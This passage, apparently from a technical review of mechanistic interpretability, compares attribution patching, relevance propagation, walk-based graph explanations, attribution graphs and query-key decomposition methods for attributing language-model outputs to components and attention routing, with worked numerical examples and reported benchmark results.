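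Actually replacing a few activations can also help correct the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the errors of many neurons have the same sign. They measure a small representative sample, add its median error to every other estimate, and use the remaining computing time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. It also helped in a 32-billion-parameter model. But adding the same constant to every unmeasured neuron's estimate doesn't change their order, so the method makes the estimates more accurate but does little to find missed neurons. When Zhang and colleagues instead learned each component's average error from earlier prompts,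 the error fell by 75% to 79% for factual recall but rose by 52% for the name task in one model.

### Relevance rules in place of gradients

Relevance patching multiplies the same difference, h − h̃, by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of by the gradient, and takes the same amount of computation. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) treat LayerNorm's normalising factor as a constant, as Ali and colleagues did for word scores, and treat each activation function as multiplication by a constant. The table shows how strongly each method's estimates correlated with the results of actual patching on 100 prompt pairs from the name task.

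| Model | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, relevance | Attention outputs, gradient | Attention outputs, relevance | Feedforward outputs, gradient | Feedforward outputs, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

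Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, so relevance passes through the softmax exactly as the gradient does. The improvement must come from the rules for LayerNorm, the activation functions and, in Gemma and Qwen, multiplicative gates. The original error therefore lay outside the attention softmax, even for attention outputs in GPT-2 large, where the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.97. This agrees with Zhang and Wang's finding that errors arise further along in the network. The experiment did not patch queries and keys, so it provides little evidence about them. Relevance patching did worst on the only model in the table with 7 billion parameters, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.62.

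In some models, the gradient estimate fails altogether. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines two models that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.089, not statistically significant. For one type of input change, the estimated effect was the largest positive one of all, but actual patching had a negative effect.

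### Holding attention fixed during a replacement

Freezing the attention weights in the backward pass discards routing, as the derivations showed. Freezing them in the forward pass too shows how much this matters. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, replaced the whole residual-stream vector at one token in one layer and let the later layers recompute. They then repeated each replacement with every later attention weight held at its original value. Over 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models, the runs with frozen weights kept 0.90 of the summed effect.

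Most of that summed effect therefore comes through content, which supports treating the attention weights as constants when one replaces a token's whole state. The figure probably understates how much routing matters in general. The prompt pairs mostly share a sentence frame, so the two runs should attend to similar places. Some replacements are made at the last token, where the model produces its answer, so they can affect the output without any attention. Positive and negative routing effects can also cancel when summed. Replacing only a query affects the output solely through attention weights, so freezing the weights of that query's head would remove the entire effect.

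Routing matters much more when a training procedure chooses what to replace. In distributed alignment search, the researcher trains a direction in the state vector and swaps only the part that lies along it. Freezing attention removed 39% of the summed effect of these swaps. In one film-review task, replacing the verb's whole state in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while replacing only the learned part produced 86%. Freezing attention removed nearly all of this difference.

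Replacing part of a state can change the output more than replacing all of it, as a two-number example from Tanyel and Ayvaz shows. In the example, the state changes by (1, 0) between the two prompts, and the output's gradient is (1, 1). Replacing the whole state changes the output by 1. Replacing only the part along the direction halfway between these two vectors changes it by 1.21, because this also moves the second number, which is the same on both prompts. Replacing the rest would move the second number back and lower the output by 0.21. The learned replacement thus creates a state that neither prompt produces. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the real replacement instead of rewarding a larger effect, most of the excess disappeared. A large effect from a learned replacement is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses that route, and a gradient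 method that gives the route a low score may be right.

### When later components compensate

Actually replacing an activation can miss effects too. Suppose a head adds 5 to the output, but replacing its activation causes a later head to add 4. Patching then measures an effect of only 1. Edin and colleagues list several known sources of such compensation: backup attention heads, feedforward neurons that normally erase part of an earlier contribution, and LayerNorm, which scales up whatever remains. They add the attention self-repair described earlier to this list.

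Kramár and colleagues count misses against the true patching effect, so if compensation makes that effect small, a small estimate counts as correct. GradDrop partly offsets this, since one of its passes blocks the gradient through the layer that compensates. Measuring only the direct effect would avoid the problem and takes little compute for all components. But a component at an earlier token has no direct effect on the next word, however much later tokens depend on its output.

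Whether compensation is an error depends on the purpose of the estimate. A prediction of what a single replacement does should include it. But researchers who look for circuits usually replace everything outside the circuit at once, which may also remove the backup. The method of Edin and colleagues estimates what happens when several interacting parts change together. This helps explain why it has the largest errors in four of the five rows in the table for single heads, yet had state-of-the-art results on a benchmark for finding circuits.

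Later layers can also work against earlier ones in an ordinary run. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". By blocking attention and patching single routes, they found that attention first carries *not* to the word *amphibian*, and attention in the middle layers then carries the combined meaning to the end of the prompt. But attention in late layers promotes words associated with amphibians, such as *frog*. When they let late heads read only the first and current tokens, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. The gain is somewhat overstated because they report the best starting layer. Still, it shows that a model can carry the right information through most of its layers and lose it near the end, so the final answer alone is a poor guide to which earlier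 messages the model computed.

### What the prompt pair leaves out

Patching tests only what differs between two prompts. Both prompts in the city pair ask for a country, so that request starts out with the same vectors in both. If a head uses the request to decide where to read, and its query is the same in both runs, then h − h̃ is zero for that query. Attribution patching and actual replacement both give the query a score of zero, and no correction to the gradient can change that. A second pair that keeps Barcelona but changes the request from country to continent would test the query, but not the city's own vectors.

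Kramár and colleagues score each head's output as well as its query, partly because the output can still differ when the query doesn't. Averaging over many pairs widens the test but can hide a component that affects only some prompts. In the name task, the researchers found a few components that responded only to one particular name, and averaging over all the names makes such a component look unimportant.

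## Splitting one forward pass into routes

Patching depends on a second prompt, and a poorly chosen one can hide components that matter. Other methods use a single run and split the model's output into contributions from separate routes. In a graph network, these routes are walks that cross several edges, so each walk's score applies to those edges jointly.

### Edges that act together

In a two-layer network that reads its output at *engines*, information about *Sequa* reaches the output only if neither the message from *Sequa* to *makes* nor the one from *makes* to *engines* is blocked. The output therefore contains the product of these two edge weights. As in the three-gate example, a first derivative gives each edge the full value of the product, so adding the edge scores counts the route twice.

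Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, use higher derivatives instead. They give each edge E a weight λ_E that applies in all T layers. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every edge weight multiplies the output by 2^T. Around the actual graph, the output is a sum of terms that each contain exactly T edge weights, and differentiating T times picks out one of them:

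$$R_B = \frac{1}{\alpha_B!} \frac{\partial^T f}{\partial \lambda_{E_1} \cdots \partial \lambda_{E_T}} \; \lambda_{E_1} \cdots \lambda_{E_T}$$

Here B is a collection of T edges that can include the same edge more than once. The factor α_B! corrects for repeats. For example, if a walk uses one self-loop twice, its term is λ²c, the second derivative is 2c, and dividing by 2 restores c. The scores of all collections add up to the output.

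A collection of edges doesn't record their order. Going from *makes* to *engines* and back uses the same two edges as going from *engines* to *makes* and back. Schnake and colleagues separate such cases by giving each layer its own copy of the edge weights, which yields one score per walk. They also show that nested first derivatives can replace the T-th derivative. For a two-layer walk from node J through K to L, the two steps are

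$$R_{KL} = \lambda_{KL}^{(2)} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \lambda_{KL}^{(2)}}, \qquad R_{JKL} = \lambda_{JK}^{(1)} \frac{\partial R_{KL}}{\partial \lambda_{JK}^{(1)}}$$

The first step scores the last message of the walk. That score depends on what K received in the layer below, so the second step differentiates the score with respect to the earlier edge. In deeper networks, this process repeats layer by layer down to the input.

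Each step here is a gradient × input calculation, which becomes noisy in deep networks and loses part of the output when there are bias terms. GNN-LRP, the method that Schnake and colleagues recommend, replaces each step with a rule from layer-wise relevance propagation. For a graph convolutional network, the rule is

$$R_{jKL} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, \hat w_{jk}}{\sum_{J} \sum_{j \in J} \lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, \hat w_{jk}}\; R_{kL}, \qquad \hat w = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$$

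Capital letters stand for nodes and lowercase letters for the entries of their vectors. Each entry k passes its relevance down to the senders in proportion to what it received from each. The constant γ increases the positive weights, so positive and negative terms are less likely to cancel in the denominator. With γ = 0, the rule gives the same scores as the nested gradients.

### A two-layer example

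In the phrase "a touching but slow film", a parser links *film* to *touching* and *touching* to *slow*. This example ignores *a* and *but*, and each remaining word starts with two numbers, one for positive evidence and one for negative: (3, 0) for *touching*, (0, 2) for *slow* and (0, 0) for *film*. For each word, the first layer adds up the positive evidence from the word and its neighbours, subtracts their negative evidence and applies ReLU. This gives 3 − 2 = 1 at *touching* and 3 at *film*. The second layer adds these two results at *film*, so the output is 4.

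With γ = 0, the first backward step gives a score of 1 to the second-layer message from *touching* to *film*. The next step splits that score into 3 from *touching* itself and −2 from *slow*. The second-layer self-loop at *film* scores 3, all of it from *touching*.

Schnake and colleagues use γ = 3 for their sentiment examples, which makes positive weights four times as large. The 3 from *touching* becomes 12, while the −2 from *slow* stays the same. Dividing the relevance of 1 in these proportions gives 12/10 = 1.2 for *touching* and −2/10 = −0.2 for *slow*.

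| Walk | Score with γ = 0 | Score with γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| slow → touching → film | −2 | −0.2 |
| touching → touching → film | 3 | 1.2 |
| touching → film → film | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 |

Both columns of scores add up to the output of 4, but neither accurately predicts the effects of both removing *slow* and removing *touching*. Setting the numbers for *slow* to zero raises the output from 4 to 6. The score of −2 with γ = 0 predicts this exactly, while the score of −0.2 with γ = 3 is ten times too small. Setting the numbers for *touching* to zero lowers the output from 4 to 0. The walks that start at *touching* add up to 6 with γ = 0 and to 4.2 with γ = 3, so the γ = 3 scores are closer here.

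### Walks through parse trees

Schnake and colleagues trained a graph convolutional network to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using each sentence's dependency tree as the graph. The network had two graph layers according to the main text and three according to the appendix, and its test accuracy was about 77%.

In one sentence with mixed sentiment, walks within "the best movies" supported the positive class and walks within "boring pictures" opposed it. For comparison, a bag-of-words model, which adds up word scores without passing messages, counted *like* as positive even though *didn't* came before it. The graph network handled the combination correctly.

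The walks also helped to explain errors. The network classified a sarcastic sentence as positive, and the highest-scoring walks were too short to connect the words that made it sarcastic. In another sentence, the network treated the name Hugh Grant as positive evidence and Sandra Bullock as negative. Averaging walk scores over the whole dataset showed a similar bias towards the name *lewis*, without anyone inspecting individual sentences.

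To test the scores, Schnake and colleagues added words to an empty graph in the order that should raise the output fastest, then removed words from the full graph in the order that should change the output least. In the first test, where higher is better, GNN-LRP scored 20.05, GNNExplainer 20.23, single-word relevance scores 19.58 and random order 15.27. In the second, where lower is better, the results in the same order were 20.12, 20.37, 21.16 and 22.89. The researchers describe GNN-LRP as systematically the best method in their benchmark, but for sentiment GNNExplainer did better in the first test.

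These tests change whole words, so they check sums of walk scores and not the scores of single walks.

### Too many walks

GNN-LRP needs one forward and backward pass for every walk. If 20 words form a chain and each word has a self-loop, there are 170 walks of two steps, 500 of three steps and about a million of ten.

One way to reduce the computation is to search for the important walks. Schnake and colleagues suggest dropping a partial walk when its score falls below a threshold. This can discard large walks whose scores cancel. In the film example, the partial walk from *touching* to *film* scores 1 with γ = 0, so a threshold of 1.5 would drop it, along with the walks of 3 and −2 that it contains. They also suggest scoring walks between groups of nodes first and then expanding only the best groups, which has the same weakness. The search used in the infection task keeps the best partial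 walk at each node. It found nearly all the true paths there, but it can also miss the best walk.

One can compute the total relevance of a set of walks without listing them. Each backward step multiplies relevance by fixed coefficients, so one can add the relevance from all partial walks that meet at a node before passing it further down, just as ab + ac equals a(b + c). To score the phrase "touching film", one keeps only the relevance at those two words in every layer. With γ = 0, a single pass then gives 6, the sum of all walks that stay within the phrase. Keeping every node gives ordinary word scores, in which positive and negative walks from the same word can again cancel.

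Graphs with only local connections can be scored in even fewer passes, because one pass can score the last step into two nodes at once if they receive messages from entirely different neighbours. Schnake and colleagues used this for an image classifier, which they treated as a graph of image positions. They needed about 49 backward passes for each block of layers and scored only where a walk entered and left a block.

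### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

A language model has far too many routes to list, and the individual entries of its vectors rarely have a clear meaning. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic address both problems by training substitutes for the feedforward layers of a small 18-layer model and of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each substitute consists of features, which are units that are active on few tokens and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as being inside an acronym. A feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of every later feedforward layer.

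With its feedforward layers replaced, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. These were prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the difference between the original and substitute activations as a fixed error term. They also hold all attention weights and the denominators in LayerNorm at the values from the original run. The links between features then become linear:

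$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here a_s is the activation of feature s, and h_t is the total input to feature t. The weight w is the derivative of h_t with respect to a_s when everything nonlinear between the two features is held constant. It covers all routes through attention heads and residual connections that don't pass through another feature. Each link is a gradient × input score with frozen attention weights, applied to a feature instead of a word.

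In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The attribution graph contains routes from *Digital*, *Analytics* and *Group* to features that promote the words' first letters, and then to the answer. *National* has almost no influence on the answer in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where later tokens attend, an effect the graph leaves out.

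The omission is more serious in the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph links the first *Sally* directly to the answer, which correctly shows what content moved but not why the model read from *Sally* rather than another word. The reason probably involves the repeated word *Aunt*, whose effect runs through queries and keys and so receives no attribution when the attention weights are frozen. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this makes the graphs "essentially useless".

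### Splitting an attention score

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to cover routing. They use the fact that the attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the receiver's vector, a fixed matrix W_QK and the sender's vector. If each vector is a sum of features plus a remainder, the score is a sum over pairs:

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j \; + \; \text{terms with a remainder}$$

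The receiver's features have activations a_i and directions v_i, and the sender's have activations b_j and directions v_j. Each product measures how much a query-side feature and a key-side feature together raise or lower the score. The remainders contain bias terms and whatever the features don't reconstruct.

To show which heads to examine, the method also splits each link between two features by attention head. If features were trained only at distant layers, information could pass between them through many different chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. Kamath and colleagues therefore train features on the residual stream at every layer, so that each link crosses only one attention layer. The drawback is that links through feedforward layers are no longer linear and may hold only close to the given prompt.

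The products explain a score, but the attention weight depends on how that score compares with the others. Suppose a token reads from two senders with scores of 8 and 4. One product adds 4 to both scores, and another adds 4 to the first sender's score alone, so each accounts for half of the first sender's score. Removing the shared product leaves that sender's attention weight at 0.982, while removing the other lowers it to 0.5. Kamath and colleagues compute the products for every sender, which provides the information needed for this comparison, but they have no automatic way to find which competing senders matter.

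### How a model checks that a banana is yellow

One of their case studies shows that freezing attention can hide part of how a model reaches its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when *red* replaces *yellow*. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the color of bananas and then compares it with the color in the question.

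Tracing the answers backwards showed that "Yes" depended on a feature for correct answers, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" depended on a feature for false statements about equalities, which received input from one for discordant statements. In both cases, much of the input came from features on the token *banana*, including features for nouns in general. The features varied somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers.

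The heads that carried this content clearly differed between the two cases. The researchers call the heads in the yellow case concordance heads and those in the red case discordance heads. Both sets operate at the position of the color word and read from *banana*, so the color affects the query and *banana* supplies the key. The product of the yellow and banana features raised the attention score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads. The product of the red and banana features did the reverse. The model therefore seems to compare the color with the fruit by varying which heads read from *banana*, and each set of heads produces a different answer from what it reads.

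Kamath and colleagues tested this by changing only the query inputs of these heads. In the yellow prompt, they weakened a yellow feature and added a red one. The concordance heads then attended less to *banana*, the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer, though turning "No" into "Yes" took larger changes. The same heads responded similarly to whether 18 + 5 = 23 or 18 + 6 = 23 was correct.

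This is strong evidence that routing decides the answer in this prompt, because the intervention didn't change these heads' values. It doesn't confirm the size of any single product, since the researchers chose how strongly to change the features. In their "Aunt Sally" experiment, they had to change the keys in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to stop the model from repeating the name. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing the keys in fewer than half as many heads was enough. Other heads had evidently been compensating, which no list of products or other decomposition of the original run could show.

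### Signals that cause attention

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid trained features altogether. Their method, ACC++, starts from a head that attends strongly to one token and looks for the earlier components responsible. It first breaks the head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

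For each k, the head compares a direction u_k in the receiver's vector with a direction v_k in the sender's vector, and σ_k is the strength of the comparison. A candidate signal is what one earlier component wrote along one of these directions. Added together, the candidates account for the head's attention scores exactly.

ACC++ then ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight instead of the score. It applies integrated gradients along a path that raises all scores together from zero to their actual values:

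$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t) \left( C_{is} - \sum_j C_{ij}\, p_j(t) \right) dt$$

C_ij is the amount that candidate i adds to sender j's score, p_j(t) is sender j's attention weight at point t on the path, and s is the sender of interest. The subtraction removes any amount that the candidate adds equally to all senders' scores. In the example with scores of 8 and 4, the part that raises both scores now gets 0, and the part that raises only the first gets 0.982 − 0.5 = 0.482. Because the path starts from equal attention, saturation at the end doesn't hide the second part.

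ACC++ removes the highest-ranked signals one at a time, recomputing the softmax, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. In the main experiments on the name task, the threshold was 2.5 divided by the number of available tokens, or 0.125 for 20 tokens. ACC++ does this separately for the query and the keys, then repeats the process for the attention heads that wrote the signals. It cannot continue through a feedforward layer to the components that caused that layer's output. For the name task in Gemma 2 2B, its circuits had an average of 215 edges, compared with 7,086 for its predecessor.

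In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell into two groups by the order of the names. When the recipient was the second of the two names at the start, four heads marked that name with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient came first, the same name-copying head received different signals, which seemed to encode the sentence's structure more generally. In Pythia 160M, the circuits differed more by the wording of the prompt.

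The removals in the search are calculations inside one head, so they show exactly how its attention would change but not how the model's answer would. Franco and colleagues tested the effect on the answer separately by weakening and strengthening the selected signals in three models on the name task. Performance changed much more than with random signals, while the residual stream stayed almost the same (cosine similarity close to 0.99). This supports the claim that the signals matter for that task.

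The explanation of the two groups has weaker support because it relies on comparing circuits and on descriptions written by a language model. A second automatic step judged whether each description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. The descriptions passed for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

### Comparing queries and keys that match

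If researchers already suspect which property a head uses, they can look for it directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare keys that match the query in one property with keys that don't:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\, k_{+}^\top\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\, k_{-}^\top\right]$$

The vector k₊ is a matching key and k₋ is a non-matching one. If all other properties have the same distribution in both groups, the difference isolates how the head compares this property. The main directions of the difference form a small subspace of the query vectors and another of the key vectors.

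Lee and colleagues applied this to prompts that list nine objects, each in a lettered box, and end with a question such as "Which box is the jam in?" A head can find the right box by the object's place in the list or by the word *jam* itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, place in the list usually occupied two or three dimensions and word identity nine or ten.

To test these subspaces, they swapped the relevant parts of the keys for the correct box and another box. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. In another test, heads picked out members of a category, such as fruit, from a list. Swapping five category dimensions again moved much, but not all, of the attention.

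In an artificial task with two known properties, swapping both properties moved all the attention. In the language models, only part of the attention moved, which suggests that the heads also use properties the researchers didn't define. The researchers also measured only how these interventions affected attention, not how they affected the model's answer.

The same work splits individual attention scores into parts for position in the list and word identity, plus an unexplained remainder. The three parts add up exactly to the score, but the interventions don't test their sizes. If the subspaces for position and word identity overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever property is subtracted first. As with the feature products, a part that is equal for all boxes can be large without affecting where the head attends.

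### Giving queries and keys a fixed share

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, propose UNPACK, a method that assigns credit to routing without gradients, trained features or interventions. It treats both attention and feedforward layers as lookups that use keys to select values. UNPACK starts from the score of the predicted word and passes credit back to the values that raised or lowered that score. In an attention head, it then splits each value's credit into equal thirds for the components that wrote the query, the key and the value.

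Unlike a gradient, this rule still gives the query credit when attention saturates. But the equal shares are a choice and don't measure how much the query mattered. For instance, if all senders had the same content, changing the query would not change the head's output, yet the query would still receive a third of the credit.

Dividing credit among the components that wrote the query has a related problem. Suppose one component adds 4 to the scores of both senders in the earlier example, another adds 4 only to the first sender's score, and only the first sender's content affects the output. UNPACK gives both components equal credit for the query, although removing the component that raises both scores wouldn't change the attention weights.

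Chen and colleagues used interventions to check the results. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they removed one component's output from the inputs of either all later attention layers or all later feedforward layers. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the resulting damage and their interaction scores was 0.72 to 0.96. For attention, the interaction scores measure how much a component's effect varies between senders, so a component that raises all attention scores equally gets zero. The test supports the interaction scores, but not the equal division of credit along routes.

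UNPACK's routes were compared with a circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small that other researchers had established by patching single paths. Three kinds of connection in that circuit each run specifically through queries, keys or values. The expected heads appeared in at least 95% of the traces, with a median rank of 3 or better. This is good evidence that the method can find the right branch, but the comparison tests only the ranking of routes, not the size of their effects.

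They also tested the word scores by setting input vectors to zero, from the most relevant word to the least and then in reverse. The average gap between the two probability curves was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.066 for AttnLRP, 0.049 for a version that freezes attention, and about zero for random scores. An earlier method that never gives negative scores reached 0.084, so word removal gives little reason to prefer UNPACK.

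### Replacing attention layers

Another option is to train a replacement for attention, as Ameisen and colleagues did for feedforward layers. Low-Rank Sparse Attention is one such replacement. Kamath and colleagues also tried multi-token transcoders, whose features move between tokens through combinations of heads. These transcoders prevent long chains of heads between features, but their reconstruction errors accumulated from layer to layer until error terms dominated the attributions. Kamath and colleagues therefore used features on the residual stream instead, so their banana experiment isn't evidence that replacing attention works.

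Franco and colleagues list two further drawbacks of such substitutes: training them can produce unstable or non-unique features, and it uses the model's activations but not its weights. An intervention on a substitute also tests only the substitute, so one has to repeat it in the original model before drawing conclusions about that model's attention.

### Exact sums and wrong predictions

An attribution graph reproduces the original model's output on its prompt exactly, because error terms make up any difference between the substitute model and the original. This exact match doesn't show that the substitute responds to changes as the original does. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and the sizes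 of the effects became less accurate than their directions. The researchers suspect that the fixed LayerNorm denominators partly cause the errors in size.

The graphs were better at ranking effects. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the original model. Attribution graphs are therefore useful for choosing which links to test, but not for predicting how much the output will change.

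A sum over the active parts of one run can also omit parts that an intervention would activate. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. In a prompt about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph doesn't include them by default. Removing the familiar-name features could activate the "can't answer" features and change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about known people with prompts about invented ones, such as "Michael Batkin".

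Contributions can also be large without being specific to the task. Chen and colleagues found that components in the first layer of GPT-2 small received high credit whether or not the prompt repeated a name. In layers 2 to 6, by contrast, heads from the known name circuit appeared among the relevant inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often when no name was repeated. Chen and colleagues conclude that the first-layer components act like a constant bias. They needed a matching prompt without the repetition to discover this, and they had no suitable prompt for the same check on a task about comparing years.
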